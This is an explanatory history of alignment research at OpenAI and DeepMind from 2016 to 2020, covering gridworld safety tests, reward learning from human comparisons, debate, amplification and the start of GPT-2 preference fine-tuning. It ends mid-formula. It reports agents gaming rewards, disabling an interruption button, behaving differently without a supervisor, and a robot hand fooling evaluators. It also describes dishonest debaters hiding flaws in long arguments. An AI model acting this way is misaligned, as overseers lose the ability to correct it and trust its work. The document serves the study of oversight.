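# How Alignment Research at OpenAI and DeepMind Moved from Reinforcement-Learning Agents to Language Models, 2019–2020

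## Alignment research on game-playing and simulated agents, 2016–2018

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers and users intend. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, did much of the early experimental work. Between 2016 and 2018, their safety teams tested ideas mostly on software agents that played video games, controlled simulated robots or moved around small grids. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI applied one of those ideas, a way of learning goals from human judgments, to systems that write text. DeepMind made a similar shift somewhat later.

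The early experiments all used reinforcement learning (RL), which the *Introduction* to OpenAI's online RL course describes as teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. An agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and in *Part 1*, the course's chapter on key concepts, "policy" and "agent" are often interchangeable. In the experiments below, the policy is a neural network that turns an observation into a choice of action. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the observation is the last few screens, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is points. Training makes moves that tend to bring points more likely in similar situations.

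A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It can write by predicting one token after another. In RL terms, it already has the form of a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. But it has no reward, because it is trained to imitate text that people have written. None of the projects from this period described below trained a language model.

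The teams used "alignment" in a narrow sense. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They considered one agent and one user, and left out of scope whose preferences should count and how to trade one person's off against another's. They judged solutions by behavior, so any policy that acts as the user intends would count. The papers of 2016 and 2017 usually speak of "accidents" and "safety" instead, but they share the central worry that an agent maximizing the reward its designer wrote down may produce a result the designer did not want.

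### The problem lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provided the first of the two lists of problems that guided this work. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may specify the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects and to reward hacking, where the agent finds a loophole that scores well but defeats the purpose. The designer may recognize good behavior but be unable to check it often, a problem the paper calls scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right but the learning process may still do damage, through dangerous experiments during training or habits that fail in a new setting. The paper uses an office-cleaning robot as its example throughout. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that people could experiment on immediately, and they thought that discussion of superintelligent agents often became speculative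 and imprecise.

They also explained why they expected trouble from agents in particular. RL ties a system closely to its surroundings, complex surroundings contain more things to break and more loopholes to exploit, and an autonomous system can cause harm that people are unable to correct. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential for harm. By that reasoning, a program that only writes text would be among the safer systems. The paper mentions a language model as a minor example of a system that might produce offensive text while being confident that nothing was wrong with it.

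A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned concerns of this kind into small tests that a program could pass or fail. Each test is a board of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In several of them, reaching the goal earns 50 points, and by default the agent loses one point per step. Besides the reward the agent sees, each board has a hidden second score, the performance function, which measures what the designer actually wanted. The paper calls a test a specification problem if the two scores differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical and the difficulty lies in earning the reward.

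The two lists overlap in four places and together name nine problems.

| Problem | Cleaning robot, 2016 | Grid world, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The agent shoves a box into a corner and cannot get it out again |
| Reward hacking (2017: reward gaming) | The robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | A boat shuttles over one scoring tile instead of rounding the track; a gardener puts a bucket on its head, and all the tomatoes look watered |
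| Scalable oversight | The robot should bin a candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, and can rarely ask whose it is | None |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A robot that is not waterproof must learn its way across an island without ever touching the water |
| Distributional shift | Cleaning methods from the office prove dangerous on a factory floor | The bridge over a lava lake lies one cell higher or lower in the test than in training |
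| Safe interruptibility | None | A tile in a corridor halts the agent half the time, and a button disables the halt |
| Absent supervisor | None | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when the supervisor is present |
| Self-modification | None | A flask of whisky gives 5 points and then makes the agent stagger about at random on its way to the gold |
| Adversaries | None | A friend or a foe guesses which of two boxes the agent will open, and places the reward accordingly |

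Four of the eight grid-world problems concern specification (side effects, reward gaming, interruptibility and the absent supervisor), and the other four concern robustness. There are nine boards because reward gaming has two. The DeepMind team kept the division between specification and robustness and soon added a third category, assurance, in the first post on its safety blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Vika (2018) announced the blog in September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

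The cell for scalable oversight is empty because Leike and colleagues left the topic out, along with reward learning. They said they considered neither topic unimportant, but found both harder to express as grid worlds. Oversight is hard to express this way because a ten-by-ten board holds no task whose result a person would struggle to judge. Researchers in SPAR, an AI safety research program, later reused the grid worlds in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), with language models as the agents.

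In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each on every board. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden score. They took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, moved back and forth on one tile of the boat race, ignored where the box ended up, and stayed under the bucket while the tomatoes dried out. A2C also learned to press the button that disables interruption. Rainbow did not learn to avoid interruptions, as expected from theory for algorithms of its type. When the bridge over the lava moved, average scores were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight into the lava. Both algorithms solved the island, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

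The failures on the specification problems reveal little. Leike and colleagues expected them, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for raising a hidden score that the agent never sees. The gridworlds work as a minimum check. An algorithm that misbehaves in one of them will probably misbehave in a larger environment, but passing proves very little, especially if the programmer has looked at the hidden score.

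In the paper's discussion, Leike and colleagues wrote that specification seemed a higher priority for safety research than robustness. An agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems because doing so earns it more reward, but it has no incentive to fix a faulty reward. They saw learning the reward from people as a general remedy, since the specification problems would disappear if the learned reward matched the hidden score. The 2018 agenda aimed to solve the whole class of specification problems this way.

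In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The boat race on the grid is a copy of this case. Clark and Amodei listed human feedback among the remedies and thought a very small amount of it might have kept the agent from circling.

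### Learning a reward from comparisons

The two laboratories tried that remedy together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid the built-in reward from the agent and let people supply the goal by choosing between video clips. The paper cites several groups who had already trained agents on human ratings or rankings, though in much simpler settings. Amodei and colleagues had also proposed a similar method, under the heading of scalable oversight, in which a model would learn to predict the reward from a few examples. They suggested simple control tasks and Atari games for the first experiments.

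Three processes run at the same time. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward predicted by a second neural network, the reward model. Meanwhile, the software takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behavior and shows each pair to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model learns to predict those choices. As the policy improves, it behaves in new ways, and the reward model also learns from people's comparisons of clips of the new behavior.

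In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons from an untrained policy that moved at random. They then reduced the rate of labeling as training went on, which left some labels for later behavior. To choose the clips, they trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

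They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The reward model nevertheless has to produce scores, since an RL algorithm needs a number to maximize. A formula from the statistics of ranking, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects the two. Let R(A) be the reward that the model predicts for clip A, added up over all its moments, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

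P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. Suppose the model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73, so people should choose A about 73 percent of the time. With no gap, the probability is 50 percent, and with a gap of 3, it is about 95 percent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

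Training uses the formula in reverse, starting with people's choices and fitting rewards that would have made those choices likely. For each comparison, the program's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. After a choice of B, the program adjusts the clips' predicted rewards to bring them closer together or reverse their order. Training counts a tie as half a choice for each clip and excludes "can't tell" answers.

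People also press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. This lowers the 73 percent to about 71 (nine tenths of 73.1, plus half of the remaining tenth) and limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95 percent. Without the correction, a single mistake on an obvious pair would result in a very large penalty and distort the rewards.

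### Results on robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed the signals that an episode had ended, because a game that stops when the player dies reveals part of the goal. Most labelers were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For the robots, their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with a short guide for each body. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

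"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated-robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper travel to the right or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons from a person, the method came close to ordinary RL trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, it did slightly better than ordinary RL. The paper tentatively suggests that the learned reward gives the agent more guidance along the way because it credits behavior that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated judge's to equally efficient, except on the task with a robot called Ant, where they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

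The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. On Enduro, a driving game in which a beginner almost never passes another car by chance, labelers rewarded any progress toward passing, and the agent outperformed the standard algorithm. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved substantially but did not match ordinary RL, even with the simulated judge. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was more negative, listing Breakout with Qbert as games where the system failed to work at all. Every result with human labels came from a single run, and an author did the labeling for two of the robot tasks. The experiments show that the method can work with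 a few thousand human choices, but they provide much less evidence of how reliably it works.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) reports that people had to watch less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The conference abstract and DeepMind's announcement both put the figure at about 0.1 percent. The appendix settings for Atari imply about 0.55 percent, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, out of 50 million steps of training. Any of these figures is low enough to make the method usable, whereas nobody could grade every move of an agent that needs thousands of hours of play. Needing so few labels also made the method cheap. Christiano et al. estimated that a day's computing for one Atari run cost about \$25, and five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage about \$36. Because labels already cost as much as computing,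 they saw little more to gain from reducing the number of labels.

The method was meant mainly for tasks without a ready-made reward, and the best-known example is a backflip. The one-legged hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The clips were 1.5 seconds long, so the person watched about 45 minutes of it. The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and judged the result much less elegant. With similar amounts of feedback, a two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. DeepMind's announcement says a non-expert could teach the backflip, but in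 the paper the researchers themselves gave the feedback for all three behaviors. The evidence from contractors covers only the standard tasks.

Two failures in this project matter for later work. The first appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels before training (offline) instead of throughout it (online). On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play. As the policy changed, the model had to extrapolate to situations no one had labeled, and the policy learned to seek out those whose reward it overestimated. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had suggested that a fixed reward function could be trained in advance to keep the agent from interfering with it, but warned that this would prevent later correction.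 The Pong failure illustrates that drawback. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training.

In the other failure, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to evaluators to be grasping it. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the evaluators sincerely approved of what they saw. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which solved the problem in that instance. They could do this because they knew what the evaluators were missing and could draw it on the screen. If the people in charge cannot tell good work from work that looks good, this kind of fix is unavailable, and the problem becomes what the 2016 list calls scalable oversight.

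In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues extended the method by combining comparisons with human demonstrations on Atari games, while other researchers worked on individual problems from the lists, such as side effects and safe interruption.

### The people and their laboratories

Three of the comparison paper's six authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and the other three, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. OpenAI's announcement also lists Alex Ray. A year earlier, when the list of concrete problems came out, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Their co-author John Schulman was already at OpenAI, and one of his RL algorithms, TRPO, trained the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments.

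The grid worlds were mainly DeepMind's work. Leike, Martic and Legg worked on them with Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq and Laurent Orseau. Outside DeepMind, Max Harms and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped develop the absent supervisor, and the philosopher Toby Ord made the suggestion that led to the tomato garden. Leike, Martic, Legg and Everitt then wrote the 2018 agenda with Vishal Maini and with David Krueger, a visiting intern from the Mila institute in Montreal. The same small group at DeepMind was thus responsible for the tests of agent safety and for half of the work on learning rewards from people. Christiano and Amodei were responsible for the other half at OpenAI. When the two laboratories announced their joint results in June 2017, they said they planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety.

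## Why the plans for supervising stronger systems called for language

Learning a reward from comparisons works only if people can tell which of two results is better. Most people can compare two short clips of a backflip, but they would struggle to compare two reports, each a hundred pages long, on whether a central bank's bond purchases had helped the economy. Reading both would take days, a decisive error might be in an appendix, and a reader without training in economics might prefer the more confident report. A system trained on such choices would learn to write convincing reports, whether or not they were right.

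In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for addressing this difficulty, which Amodei and colleagues had named scalable oversight. In all three, AI systems help a person judge the work of an AI system.

### Three ways to judge a long report

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to debate each other. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training adjusts both agents to win more often. Neither is instructed to lie, and they may give the same answer. After training, a user can ask for an answer without holding the debate.

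One of their examples is a request for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the technical name for those bond purchases. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each write a summary, and the judge reads neither in full. Suppose Alice objects that a growth figure on page 62 of Bob's summary contradicts its source, and shows the judge both passages. Bob replies that the figure comes from a later revision of the data, and shows the revision. They continue until they disagree about something the judge can check, and by then the judge may have read three pages. The agents choose which passages to reveal, but the scheme fails if they can forge them.

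The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought this had to be tested by experiment, and used the board game Go to explain why they hoped it was true. A novice cannot judge a single move by a champion program, but can watch two copies of the program play to the end and count the score. If both players are strong, one game is good evidence about all the games they might have played. They hoped that, in the same way, one line of argument between strong debaters could stand in for the whole tree of possible objections and replies.

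A comparison with complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, shows what the opponent adds. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple program H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Unaided, H can settle only easy problems. If one agent may supply evidence x, H can confirm a claim whenever the following holds:

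there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

They likened this case to ordinary RL from human judgments, where a person has to recognize a good result but need not produce it. An opponent who may reply y makes the test stricter:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Now Alice needs a statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make. Further rounds add more alternating statements and replies. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can lead H to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than anyone could wait.

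Counting prime numbers is one of their examples. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 2^20 numbers (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some simple arithmetic and checks one number instead of about a million. But the result assumes perfect play, so Bob must always know which half contains the error.

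*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed teamwork instead of a contest. In its scheme, iterated amplification, a human expert trains a system to answer questions and uses copies of that system as assistants. The expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy, and combines the replies into an answer. The system then trains on that answer and learns to produce such answers by itself. At first its replies are random, and the expert can answer only questions that need no help. Once the system has learned those, the expert can use it for slightly harder ones, so the expert and the copies can always answer slightly harder questions than the system can by itself. To save the expert's time, a second network learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines replies, and this network generates the training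 data.

For the summary of quantitative easing, the question might be whether its conclusion holds. The expert asks one copy what evidence the conclusion rests on and another whether the statistics in chapter four support it. The copies have already been trained on easier questions of the same kind, down to questions about a single table or sentence, so the expert never has to read all hundred pages. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei gave the similar example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The expert applies their own standards for a good answer when choosing the sub-questions and using the replies, without a separate reward to define those standards.

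DeepMind's version, recursive reward modeling, was part of the 2018 agenda by Leike and colleagues. It repeats the reward learning of 2017 in stages. People first train an agent on a narrow task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, which in turn can help with the next. For the summary, one helper might check the calculations, another condense the argument, and another compare the citations with their sources. A person can judge each of these small jobs, and so can train the helpers by reward modeling. The person then uses the helpers' findings to compare two full summaries, and those comparisons train the reward model for the agent that writes them. Leike and colleagues used a fantasy novel and a research paper as their examples.

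Their scheme assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They noted that this fails for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but thought it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. They also warned that the new agent may do anything in aspects of the work that the helpers overlook, and that a helper's small mistakes may lead to larger ones in the agent trained with its help. They regarded the scheme as a form of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. Amplification differs from debate mainly in that independent copies with no stake in the outcome answer the sub-questions, rather than agents defending a position.

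### Tests without words

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Given six pixels chosen at random from the written strokes, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time, and given four, 48.2 percent. In the debate, two players who saw the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four, even though Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies for each picture and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

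Part of this gain came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The honest player then won 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. This version is a fairer comparison with random pixels, and its results were 15 and 11.5 points higher. The players were search programs that explored thousands of continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can do better when opponents choose its evidence, but not that training would produce good debaters.

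Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. In another task, the system had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. One can split a 64-shuffle question in two by asking where the item lands after 32 shuffles and then where an item at that position lands after 32 more. A hand-written program split the questions in place of the human expert.

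The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments showed that training could remain stable even though the system was learning from a team that consisted largely of its own unreliable copies. But the program always knew the right way to split a question, and the researchers wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can do this for interesting real tasks.

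Leike and colleagues set out recursive reward modeling as a direction for research and did not test the recursion.

### The published case for language

In all three schemes, a person and a machine have to exchange reasons. A debater explains why a figure is wrong, an assistant reports what a chapter claims, and a helper points out a citation that does not support its sentence. The tests of 2018 left this exchange out. Their pixels could not be ambiguous or misleadingly phrased, their classifiers had no prior opinions, and their hand-written programs never asked badly chosen questions. The open questions were about these problems, so better results on digits or shuffles could not have answered them.

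In May 2018, Irving and colleagues named debate in natural language as their eventual goal, but said they used images to avoid the complexities of language, because dialogue systems still fell far short of people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected that imitating a human expert on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. The argument for using language was weaker at DeepMind, where Leike and colleagues treated natural language as one of several ways to improve feedback, and their agenda covered any task that an agent could perform on a computer.

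OpenAI made the argument publicly when it first applied reward learning to a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) said that "natural language is particularly important when an agent must communicate back to a human", and cited the three proposals of 2018. This communication was meant to help the person give the agent more accurate feedback. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), made a stronger claim, calling language "a necessary ingredient for algorithms such as amplification and debate". It explained that these methods aim at the reasoning behind people's preferences, and that the video games and simulated robots of earlier work do not capture the complexity of language. It added that training can include a criterion such as "don't lie" only once the system uses language.

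The argument supports studying language, but it gives less support to the experiments that followed, in which labelers compared short texts without debate or assistance from a machine. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that the engineering work lost its connection to the three proposals almost immediately.

### People in place of machines

Meanwhile, some of the same researchers looked for a way to study arguments in words before any machine could produce good ones. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed experiments with people as both the debaters and the judge. They called for social scientists because most machine learning researchers lacked the training to design such experiments. They announced on OpenAI's website that the laboratory was starting this work and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

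Irving and Askell suspected that judges must reason above some threshold for debate to help. Judges who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief when someone exposes it would reach better answers with debaters than alone, but debate would worsen the judgments of those who like to hear their prejudices confirmed, because they would reward debaters for playing to them. Irving and Askell did not know on which side of the threshold ordinary people fall, or whether training could move them across it. Irving and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2018, citing evidence that people rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

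Their informal trials showed how much the outcome of a debate depends on its setup. In one game, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But a judge could get around the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI debater might not. In another trial, experts debated whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. Even the layperson who sat through the debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

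A team at OpenAI took up the work in the second half of 2019. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the team's experiments with people, had earlier been a research assistant to Shane Legg at DeepMind, according to an interview with her on the podcast AXRP (2021). In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they first collected verdicts from online workers and compared them statistically with verdicts reached without a debate, but the workers hurried. The team then switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Some of these judges spent about an hour on a debate and still could not reliably find the right answer.

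The team then set a stricter target, which was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from a book of physics puzzles. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The correct answer is that the level stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

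In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often evaded questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking new ones. The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater makes a few claims, the opponent objects to some, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim. This repeats until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

Ambiguity then became the main problem. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and its air together, greater displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not change. The debater used whichever meaning suited each objection, and the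 opponent had too few words to explain the trick.

Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about the later argument, so it must either commit to one meaning or give inconsistent answers, which the questioner can quote to the judge. Software can easily make such copies, but human debaters had to imitate them, for instance by going back to the earlier point and replaying the debate. Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples and extended the range of problems that idealized debaters could settle.

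### Arguments with a hidden flaw

None of these repairs solved a more serious problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody has found.

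The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and cites a test that detects this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie, and no known method can find them. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and nearly all of the resulting claims will be true.

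This is the prime-counting debate of 2018, except that Bob no longer knows which half contains the error. He knows only that an error exists, and his opponent can claim the same about Bob's proof. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. In the other 98 percent of cases, the judge can't tell the false argument from a sound one.

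Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that one kind of proof is much easier to trust than the other. They worried more about the physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct such arguments for every puzzle they had studied. The debater chooses a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough unchallenged false claims to support nearly anything.

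Length alone does not reveal the trick, because honest arguments for a lay audience also grow long. An expert may be 90 percent sure of an answer from experience but unable to write out a step-by-step argument that justifies the same confidence to a layperson. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the puzzles, two that they had expanded less than halfway already contained around 30 claims each.

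They concluded that it had been "overly optimistic" to expect debate to verify any conclusion backed by an argument whose individual steps a person could understand, however many steps it had. They now thought people could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays sound unless many steps fail. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them, and that the same limit might apply to iterated amplification.

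### Debate since language models learned to argue

Irving and Askell used people as debaters because language models could not yet debate in prose. Models now can, but the debates are still difficult to judge. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) introduces recent experiments with the example of a big report on public policy or science that its readers cannot check. Sam Bowman's group at the AI company Anthropic made debate between AI systems under a human moderator its main project in this area, and his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces the idea to the 2018 paper. Some later experiments tested whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. This is a less demanding standard than the one Barnes and colleagues had set, because judges can improve significantly and still be wrong too often to be relied on.

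The general promise of 2018 remains unfulfilled, and much of the work on it since has been mathematical. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form, prover–estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that in earlier step-by-step protocols a dishonest debater could easily set the honest one a problem too hard to solve. The new protocol is meant to prevent this, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities of individual claims do not overturn the conclusion. This condition resembles the exception Barnes and Christiano made for robust arguments. A long proof in which every step is essential may well fail to meet it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this theoretical work.

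Even where the condition holds, a developer who relied on the protocol would have to assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, which the experiments with people were meant to establish. Current models already apply much of what they learn on checkable questions to questions that are harder to check, so training by debate would be useful in practice only if it made that transfer more reliable at a cost developers would accept.

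## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

In September 2019, while some researchers at OpenAI were still using people as stand-ins for AI debaters, Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 reward-learning method to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. The team of eight included Christiano, Brown and Amodei from the Atari and robot experiments, Irving from the debate proposal, and Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI said the aim was to move safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans".

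The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it four tasks, all of which involved continuing a text. In two of them, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labelers looked for "positive and happy" continuations in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in the other. The remaining two tasks were summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and summarizing Reddit posts. For these, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after the text and let the model write up to 75 tokens.

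### From four options to one score

Labelers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read the opening text and picked the best of four continuations. In 2017 people had compared clips in pairs, but reading an article takes much longer than watching a clip, and four options made better use of each reading. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used that scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, careless labelers could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

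The reward model gives each continuation y of a text x a score r(x, y). A four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into predictions. The predicted probability that a labeler picks option b is

P(b) = exp r(x, y_b) / (exp r(x, y_0) + exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2) + exp r(x, y_3))

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. The first option therefore gets a probability of 61 percent, and each of the last two gets 8 percent. The training penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen option, which is 0.49 if the first option was chosen and 2.49 if the last was.

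The paper omits the minus sign from this loss, printing it as the average of log P(b). Minimizing the printed formula would give the labelers' choices as little probability as possible. The results below show that the experiments used the correct sign.

The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it kept what GPT-2 had learned about English. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network as both reward model and policy. They had at most 60,000 labeled comparisons for training the reward model and two million practice texts for the policy, and could not get one network to do both jobs well without overfitting the labels, so they trained two. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts written by the original GPT-2.

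### The penalty for drifting

The policy also started as a copy of GPT-2. An RL algorithm called PPO trained it to write text that the reward model scored highly. Without any restraint, this training makes the text incoherent. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, and the policy learned to answer every prompt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this output a 99.97 percent chance of being positive. Adding a bonus for varied output made the text more varied, but it was still nonsensical.

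The researchers therefore subtracted a charge from the score. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy in training gives to continuation y, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the original model gives to it. Training maximizes the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

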